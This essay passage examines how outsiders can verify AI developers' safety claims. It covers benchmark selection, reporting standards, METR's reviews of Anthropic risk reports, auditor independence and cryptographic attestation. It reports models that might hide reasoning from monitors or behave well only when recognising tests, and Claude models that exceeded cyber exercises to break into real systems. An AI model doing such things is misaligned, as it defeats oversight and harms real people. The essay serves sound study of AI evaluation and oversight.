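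McCaslin and colleagues cite *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) for evidence that companies have tested several variants of a model to fit a particular benchmark. If a company enters ten equally good variants and publishes only the best score, the effect is the same as running one model ten times and publishing the best result. If the variants differ, the winner may suit the voters on one website without being better at anything else.

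These scores are now only of historical interest, since OpenAI reports 97.6% for Astra on FrontierMath's hardest problems, but the difficulty remains. In September 2026, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said it might reverse the change because the higher score came from a setting that customers could not buy.

The second version of Epic's model is an even harder case, because each hospital trains its own copy. Michigan and Emory both use "version 2", but their copies were trained on different patients' data. A buyer can deal with this by repeating the developer's tests on the installed software. If the developer does not allow that, an attestation might show which model is running.

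### What better reporting can do

Some of these problems seem to need fuller documentation more than outside testing. If developers described their methods in enough detail, experts could judge the evidence. A specialist who knew that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes could have predicted trouble without examining any patients. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), similarly treats good reporting as a condition for informed decisions and meaningful oversight.

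McCaslin and colleagues turned this idea into a standard called STREAM, in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, non-profit organisations and AI companies. The first version covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, concern the danger each test is relevant to, how the test works, how the developer drew out the model's best performance, the scores, the comparison with human performance, and the conclusions. As McCaslin and colleagues stress, STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the tests, so a developer could report a useless test perfectly.

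Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the documents for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed at the time. Some of the standard's 28 criteria are alternatives to each other, which left 23 to compare. Of these, 16 were met at least partly by one or more of the documents, including eight that were met in full. None of the documents met the other seven. For example, no developer specified a result that would have changed its conclusion or fully described how it had prompted the model.

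All three researchers had helped write the STREAM standard, so they had an interest in finding it useful. They reduced the scope for bias by having two people score most tests separately and inviting the companies to object. The companies had written their documents before STREAM existed, so the scores reflect common practice in spring 2025 but don't show whether the standard improves it.

OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a test of practical virology, which suggests that the newer model was no more dangerous. But OpenAI had used an easier form of the test, with one correct answer per question. When the test's creators asked both models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The creators published their recommendation for the harder form only after OpenAI's report. Because OpenAI had disclosed the format, a specialist could have suspected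 that the easier test missed a difference between the models, but confirming it took a new test.

Google DeepMind's document compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the other three. This comparison changes how a reader sees the risk, and Reed and colleagues did not need access to the model to make it. But the comparison is uneven on the virology test, because the experts took a harder version than the model did.

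STREAM therefore helps with each of the five claims, but to very different degrees:

| Claim | What STREAM asks the developer to report | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The figures are right | Number of questions, scoring method, number of runs and margin of error | Whether someone else would get the same figures |
| No bad results are missing | Typical scores, results under other conditions and what would disprove the conclusion | Runs and tests that the developer does not mention |
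| The results hold in the reader's setting | The danger the test is relevant to, and how people perform on it | Whether success in the test means success in a real laboratory |
| Nobody missed a failure | An example question, and disagreements over what the results mean | Failures that nobody has found |
| The product is the system described | The exact version tested, and which safeguards were on | Whether customers receive that version |

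The standard would do the most to reduce selective reporting, because a developer that has to report the average score and the number of runs cannot present the best of ten runs as typical without lying. It would do less to reveal failures the developer missed, although an expert who sees how narrow a test is may think of something the developer did not try.

The length of documents and inconsistent testing also limit how much experts can judge from them. Campsie and colleagues collected about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards, which would take about 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute. They also found that developers often run different tests, or run the same test under different conditions. A common standard would make the results easier to compare. Developers could also help by explaining their corrections, as Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel suggested after OpenAI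 changed its results for Astra.

Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as questions that would teach a reader how to make a pathogen. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show this material to an outside body, like a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the document. The public then has to rely on that body's judgement of the evidence.

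## What independent evaluation adds, and where it too fails

Since 2025, Anthropic has let METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, read fuller versions of its risk reports than the public sees. METR then publishes its own review of each report. These reviews are unusually good evidence of what outsiders can learn when they see more than a company's public documents, and of what they still cannot check.

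### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

| Review | What METR saw beyond the public text | METR's view of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The full report, an internal review, sample test data, written answers, one staff interview | Agreed that the risk was low |
| March 2026, sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Five redacted passages, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible |
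| May 2026, automated research | Some non-public material | Agreed, but not on the report's evidence |
| October 2026, misalignment | The full report only | Agreed, as a best guess |
| November 2026, automated research | The full report, extensive internal data, interviews with researchers | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might have crossed a warning threshold |

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), argued that there was very little risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by secretly sabotaging safety research. Part of the argument was that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so Anthropic can check that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. But if training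 has penalised a model for writing down certain thoughts, it may have learned to leave them out.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first answered that this kind of training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. There is no sign that Anthropic had lied. It checked its belief because METR asked a precise question, which a reader of the public report would not have known to ask.

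An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. Anthropic dealt with many of them, and the final review listed three significant problems and nine minor ones, some of them new. METR still thought Anthropic was too confident in its tests, because Opus 4 might recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. METR considered this unlikely to matter much in a model with such limited abilities.

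METR also compared the full report with the public version and confirmed that Anthropic had marked all its redactions and that they were small. The only ones that affected METR's conclusions concerned the differences between models, including how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. METR could not verify those computing estimates. It had also hoped to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether their accounts agreed, but managed to speak to only one.

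Anthropic revised its next report during the review too. METR published separate reviews of the versions it received on 11 February and 3 March 2026, and recommended the first review to readers because it covered the report as originally submitted. If METR had published only its review of the corrected version, readers could not have told how much correction the report had needed.

METR again agreed with the conclusion but found several supporting claims weak. It knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, which suggested there might be more. Its confidence also rested partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. For the later version, METR (2026) drew on its own tests of the model as well as Anthropic's material.

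The May 2026 review was harsher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, but based this mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Suppose the survey had asked whether the model could already replace an engineer, and all 16 had said no. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, up to about 17% of its staff could still have disagreed. The staff could also be wrong, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

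METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Correcting this would raise the upper limit in the example above only from 17% to 18%. METR's larger objection was that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, whatever the answers were. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report. METR still judged the evidence inadequate in an updated review that took account of Anthropic's planned changes.

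In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the risk that a model would cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk low as of July. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

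Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons to withhold them, but public readers would still have formed too favourable an impression. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also contains Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but a review by the company's own model cannot replace one by an outsider.

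The November review concerned another section of the same report. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement may have been true, but it would have been more informative to give the speedup as "roughly two".

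METR has agreed in all five reviews that the risk was low, so the arrangement has not yet been tested in the hardest case, where the reviewer concludes that a model is dangerous but the company wants to keep using it.

### What different kinds of access can show

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish access to a model's answers, to its internal workings, and to information about how the developer built and uses it. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test:

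| Access | What the evaluator can do | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Compare the model's answers to obvious tests with its answers to realistic requests | Differences in situations they did not try |
| Internals | Look for internal signs that the model has recognised a test, and see what happens when they suppress those signs | How training produced the behaviour, and how the company uses the model |
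| Staff and records | Find out what training rewarded, read internal test results and ask about incidents | Anything that the records omit and staff do not know or mention |

Querying a system is enough for some evaluations. The researchers who found that face recognition products worked badly for darker-skinned women needed only photographs and the products' outputs. A language model accepts a much wider range of inputs, so evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of them. Casper and colleagues argue that access to a model's internals lets evaluators search for failures more systematically. Evaluators can also retrain a copy to test whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it.

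Developers worry that such access could lead to leaks of their models. Casper and colleagues suggest that evaluators could run their analyses through a restricted connection or at a secure site, without holding a copy of the model.

An evaluator can gain more of one kind of access without gaining the others. According to Brinsa, METR used internal measurements and interviews to study how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, but neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Without that access, METR could not rerun a test, though it could ask researchers what a score meant.

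Some evaluators test a company's safeguards directly. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and also found new vulnerabilities.

Deeper access can also lead to firmer conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside these companies would start to operate outside the companies' control. METR (2026) says its access let it put a bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. It also prefers regular assessments of a whole company to an assessment of each model at release, because a model may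 be doing important work inside a company long before the public hears of it.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At the highest, auditors would continuously verify a company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tried to deceive them. The researchers recommend the first level as a baseline for developers of the most advanced models, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

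Such a scale would help readers because "independently audited" can describe very different work. METR's 2025 review drew on one interview and on computing estimates it could not verify, so it relied heavily on Anthropic's honesty. Under a common scale, METR could have stated this reliance in the review's heading. But the level would describe only how rigorous the audit was, and a very rigorous audit could still conclude that a company is unsafe.

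### Outsiders who find flaws without an invitation

Companies invite few evaluators, and many people find flaws without being invited. In 2023, researchers discovered that ChatGPT could reveal text from its training data, including personal information. They told OpenAI privately and waited 90 days before publishing, a practice known as coordinated disclosure.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) argues that independent researchers who evaluate AI models risk losing their accounts or even being sued. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour can look like misuse, and a company's terms may forbid it. Researchers who fear these consequences may avoid the most sensitive subjects or not report what they find. The paper proposes that companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith research, and that they give researchers a way to avoid or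 appeal against suspension.

The proposed protection covers only people who follow rules, such as reporting a flaw promptly and not harming other users. Without these rules, a company could reasonably object that anyone caught misusing a model would claim to be a researcher. A company can check whether someone reported a flaw more easily than it can judge their motives.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) adds proposals for what happens after someone finds a flaw. Researchers would use a standard report form, companies would accept reports on a wide range of flaws, and a coordinating body would pass each report to everyone it concerns. Developers build their models in similar ways, so a flaw in one may also exist in another. If a researcher tells only the first company, users of other companies' models may remain exposed.

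Uninvited researchers can find problems that an invited evaluator might never look for. A speaker of a less common language may notice that a chatbot gives bad medical advice in that language, even though nobody tested it there. But these researchers can usually only query the model, so they may be unable to find out why it fails or whether the developer already knew.

### Who chooses, pays and edits the evaluators

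Developers choose most of the evaluators they work with and can end the relationship. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has close ties to Anthropic, too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced how it ran its pilot assessment.

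METR said publicly that the evidence for one of Anthropic's main safety claims was inadequate, and Anthropic gave it more access a few months later. This weakens the charge that METR is too friendly to be useful. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can criticise Anthropic but cannot compel it to act. Readers also cannot know whether METR has softened any criticism to keep its access.

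Publication has also depended on the company's consent. Anthropic reviewed METR's 2025 report before publication under a non-disclosure agreement, though METR understood that the review was meant to protect confidential information, and Anthropic changed nothing. For the misalignment review in October 2026, Anthropic could still have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it did neither.

The terms improved that month. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR evaluators received access similar to an employee's and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. But Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information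 could help other developers move faster.

The redactions make METR's main finding hard to judge. According to Brinsa, most of the METR team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. One analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR based its estimate partly on evidence it could not publish. It told readers where the redactions mattered and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

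Payment creates another problem. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic, with each company expecting to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, although it thinks the money should come from a common pool or from government. It says neither kind of funding exists yet.

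Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but a finding that Claude was unsafe could disrupt Accenture's own work and embarrass it with clients it had recommended the model to.

Evidence from another industry suggests that how auditors are paid matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat, India, which had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other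 people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Repeating a pollution measurement is much easier than repeating a judgement about a model's motives. But AI evaluation could adopt all of the experiment's changes, and the fixed fee from a common fund is close to what Anthropic says it would prefer.

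### Immature tests and their risks

An independent evaluator with complete access may still lack a good test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra works at METR and offers an insider's view of the field, though the essay is a personal one. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found similar doubts about the science as outside testing expands at Anthropic and OpenAI.

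Cotra concludes that evaluators should behave more like scientists than like auditors who approve or reject a company's claims, and should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside experts could then form their own opinions and tell careful evaluators from lenient ones. METR's November assessment shows how difficult this is, because the company often most wants to protect the evidence that experts would need to check the evaluator's work.

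Testing itself can also cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards turned off. The institute deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute published a report of the incident and no longer allows internet access by default.

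Outside involvement contributed to an earlier set of incidents, but it also helped uncover one of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. An evaluation partner had built all the tests, and a configuration error connected them to the internet while the models were told they had no access. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records. The fourth was in a set of records that the search had missed and that the company noticed only while gathering material for METR.

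Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases of similar severity. Anthropic itself found the missed incident, because it had to give complete records to METR, an outside evaluator. This benefit of independent evaluation does not depend on how good the evaluator's tests are.

Evaluators who hold confidential information also become targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but giving more evaluators employee-level access will create more places from which a company's secrets could leak.

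### New York City's hiring audits

A legal requirement could stop companies from refusing an audit. New York City introduced one for software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers to have an independent auditor test such a tool for bias within the year before they use it. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

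The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the share of the most selected group. Suppose a tool recommends 200 of 500 men for an interview and 120 of 400 women:

(120 ÷ 400) ÷ (200 ÷ 500) = 30% ÷ 40% = 0.75

American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and comply with it, though the employer may still be breaking other laws against discrimination. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. A program that picked names at random would do very well on the audit, because it doesn't examine whether the tool identifies good candidates.

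Many employers can avoid the audit. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that play a dominant part in a decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer that decides the law does not apply has nothing to publish, so outsiders cannot distinguish a company without such a tool from one that is ignoring the law.

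The city has done little to find out which is which. The New York State Comptroller (2025) reported in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. Candidates are unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer has used. The department checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

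The law gave the public a few results that employers probably would not have published otherwise. But an employer can comply with an audit that doesn't cover the questions that matter to job candidates. A requirement for AI developers could fail in the same way if it requires an auditor without specifying what the auditor must test, or lets each developer decide which models the requirement covers.

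### Commitments and proposals in 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that every leading AI company give outside evaluators continuous access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects to the comparison because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator, but Anthropic can withdraw METR's access.

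The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, broadened the commitment to outside evaluation. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They must also set up internal safety teams by then.

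Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors start. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) notes that there are also no standards for what evaluators inside a company may see or how they should report it. A company might therefore keep its promise by hiring a firm to check whether it follows its own procedures, without anyone outside the company testing a model. If the auditor's report stays private, the public will learn little more than the auditor's name.

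There may also be too few qualified people to meet the short deadline. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so money is available for at least some of this work. But evaluators need to understand the most advanced models, and many people who do already work for the companies that build them. Someone who moves from a developer to an evaluator has the necessary knowledge, but also has friends at the company and perhaps shares in it. Independence rules strict enough to avoid the problem that Gyges describes would exclude some of the best-qualified evaluators.

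Brundage and colleagues offer the clearest way to make the commitments more specific. Each company could state which assurance level its auditor will reach, and the auditor could publish what access it had and which claims it could not verify. METR already does much of this voluntarily.

### Why evaluators need good documentation

Access is of limited use to an evaluator who does not know where to look. Suppose a model could fail in 100 areas, and the developer has tested 80 properly and neglected the other 20. An evaluator has 15 working days and needs one day to test each area. If the evaluator chooses areas at random, an average of only three of the 15 tests will fall in neglected areas. With an accurate record of what the developer has tested, the evaluator can use all 15 days to test neglected areas.

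The record might be wrong, so the evaluator should spend some time checking it. They could spend ten days on neglected areas and five on areas the developer says it has tested. If eight of the developer's 80 claims are false, five random checks have a 42% chance of catching at least one. The evaluator would still cover more than three times as many neglected areas as without the record.

In its 2025 review, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it wanted to rely on, including that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability and that METR had all the tools needed to get the best performance from the model. Anthropic had to confirm or reject each assumption and explain why. To do so, Anthropic had to document facts that were not in the report, and one of its answers later needed correction.

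Vague claims are much harder to test. Cotra argues that companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are often too imprecise to verify or disprove. METR had the same difficulty with Anthropic's claim about "complex" tasks, and suggested that the company state the length of task the model could complete while hiding its reasoning. An evaluator can look for a counterexample to a claim about hour-long tasks, but if the claim is about "complex" tasks, the company can always reply that the task was not complex enough.

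Missing records can also make a report of no incidents meaningless, because incidents may have happened without being recorded. Anthropic's 2025 report relied partly on not having found worrying incidents, and METR recommended that the company put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers.

The same applies outside the largest AI companies. The Michigan researchers could explain much of the gap between their results and Epic's because they knew how Epic had defined sepsis. Without that information, they could still have shown that the model performed badly at their hospitals, but other hospitals would have found it harder to tell whether to expect the same problem.

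## Technical proofs that a document matches its system

An evaluator with access to a company's staff and records can ask which version of a model a report describes, but everyone else has to trust the company's account. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's minister of digital affairs, argues in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that outsiders currently cannot confirm that the system a company tested is the one they are using, or that the company's record of the test is complete. Tang notes that the "Model 4.5" people use today may differ from the "Model 4.5" they use tomorrow.

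Tang proposes that developers publish a unique identifier for every version they release, record the tests for their system cards inside secure hardware, and place a copy of the model in escrow so that people can check it later.

### A signed record of one test

Suppose Jigsaw wants to convince a newspaper that version 5 of its toxicity classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test comments correctly, without giving anyone the model. It could adapt a procedure from *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025).

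Jigsaw first publishes a hash of the model's weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, 64 characters long with the common SHA-256 function. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. An auditor publishes hashes of the test comments and the scoring code.

One of them then starts an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. As the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software inside and signs the result with a secret key. The chip's manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature. Jigsaw and the auditor send the enclave the weights and the test, both encrypted, only after checking that it is running the software they agreed on.

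The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the score, along with a signed record for a public log:

| Entry in the record | What a reader compares it with |
|---|---|
| Hash of the model | The hash in Jigsaw's model card |
| Hash of the test comments and scoring code | The hashes the auditor published |
| Hash of the enclave's software | The hash a programmer gets by building the software from its public source code |
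| Score: 90% | The score in the model card |
| Signature | The chip manufacturer's certificate |

If everything matches, the newspaper knows that a model with this fingerprint got this score on this test, even though it hasn't seen the model or the comments. If the auditor publishes the comments later, anyone can hash them and confirm that the enclave used those same comments.

The newspaper still doesn't know which model answers its own requests. Schnabl and colleagues would therefore have the developer run the public service in an enclave too. The enclave would load only a model whose hash matched the audited model's, and would sign each answer. The hashes also need to cover the filters, instructions and settings around the model, because a developer can change a product's behaviour without changing the weights.

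Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and tested Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. At the speed they measured, processing 100,000 tokens in the enclave would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80. An ordinary graphics chip (GPU) would need about eight minutes and cost 12 cents. Most of this 48-fold cost difference comes from using a general-purpose processor instead of a GPU, since the same kind of processor cost $2.61 without an enclave.

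The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers tested a compressed version. Their procedure can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the full model 58.9%, though they also ran with different limits on text length.

### Whom the reader still has to trust

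Newer GPUs have secure modes, which should reduce the computing overhead considerably. *LLMs in Cloud*, a 2026 survey of the field, describes a 2025 evaluation that ran models with up to 70 billion parameters on secure processors and GPUs. Google DeepMind has since used a secure GPU to let outsiders test its commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) put the overhead at less than 5%, but they did not measure it themselves. They took the figure from a 2023 post by Nvidia, which makes the chips.

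The evaluators were AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI used prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons that no model had ever processed, and the Singapore institute used its own. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see their prompts or the answers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares hiding the prompts to keeping exam questions from a student until the exam begins.

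Secret code makes such an arrangement harder. An enclave protects data from the computer's owner, but a program inside it could still copy the evaluator's prompts and send them out. Each side could rule this out by reading the other's code, but a developer may want to hide part of its own. Trask and colleagues therefore propose that the hidden part use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers, which cannot send anything over a network.

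The pilot did not fully achieve this. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source operations would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted that some of the code would remain closed to inspection. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that signed and verified the attestation. The pilot gave the evaluators much better protection than sending their prompts to an ordinary service, but they still had to place considerable trust in Google. Trask and colleagues published no scores, so readers cannot use the pilot to check a claim about Gemini.

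Faulty software can also undermine sound hardware. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a flaw, since fixed, that could have exposed users' messages while the attestation still appeared valid. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that a reader needs to trust only one of them. But each additional enclave adds another place where the weights or the test could leak.

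Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now slow such evaluations more than computing does. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research between a US government AI centre and OpenMined, the non-profit whose software ran the pilot.

### Signed credentials

A much simpler method is to attach a digitally signed statement to the document. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, has a common format for these statements, called verifiable credentials. An auditor could sign a statement that the model with a particular hash scored 90% on its test, and Jigsaw could attach the statement to the model card. The newspaper would check the signature with the auditor's public key. If Jigsaw changed the score to 95%, the signature would no longer match.

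Credentials work for data as well. A news publisher could sign a statement that it had licensed an archive, identified by its hash, to Jigsaw for training. No test of the finished classifier could show that the archive was licensed. An issuer can also give a credential an expiry date, or withdraw it after finding a mistake.

Signing costs almost nothing and requires no special hardware, but a signature proves only who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. A careless auditor can sign a wrong score, and a developer can sign its own claims, so a credential is only as trustworthy as its issuer. The enclave's record is stronger evidence for a test score because the machine that signs it also runs the test. No computation can check whether the people in a dataset gave their consent, so a signed statement from someone who would know may be the best evidence available.

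### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. The developer first publishes a commitment to its model. This commitment works like a hash but includes random numbers so that it reveals nothing about the weights. The developer then runs the model and produces a proof that the committed model gave a particular answer. The reader has to trust the cryptography and the program that checks the proof, but not a chip manufacturer or cloud company.

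Checking can take much less work than repeating the computation. Language models spend much of their time multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose that table A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), table B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and a developer claims that their product, C, has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The reader picks two random numbers, such as 1 and 10, and calculates:

B × (1, 10) = (65, 87)

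A × (65, 87) = (239, 543)

C × (1, 10) = (239, 543)

The last two results agree, as they must if C is correct. If the developer had written 51 instead of 50, the last line would end in 553. The check saves no work on tables this small, but on tables with 1,000 rows and columns it replaces a billion multiplications with three million. If the reader chooses each random number from a million possibilities, an incorrect C will pass at most one time in a million. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate checks of this kind and apply them to numbers the reader cannot see.

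Producing the proof is the expensive part. In 2025, Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, could prove an answer from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Two much faster systems appeared in November 2026. One is FlashProve, which Anthropic built with outside researchers, and the other is Sable, which Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes and compares with FlashProve:

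| System | Model | Measured cost | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | Under 25 seconds to prove | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds to prove, 2.4 seconds to check | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens, 19 seconds to check | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 111 tokens proved per second | Yes |

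Proving an answer with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. These overheads may be too high for every chatbot reply, but they are manageable for a test. FlashProve normally checks one token of output after a passage of 1,024 tokens, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. At the speed in the table, a test with 1,000 questions of that length would take about two and a half hours on one high-end GPU.

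Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could reveal when a service has secretly substituted another model to save money. Sable could do this for companies that host open-weight models, but it is less suitable for closed models because repeated proofs would eventually leak their weights.

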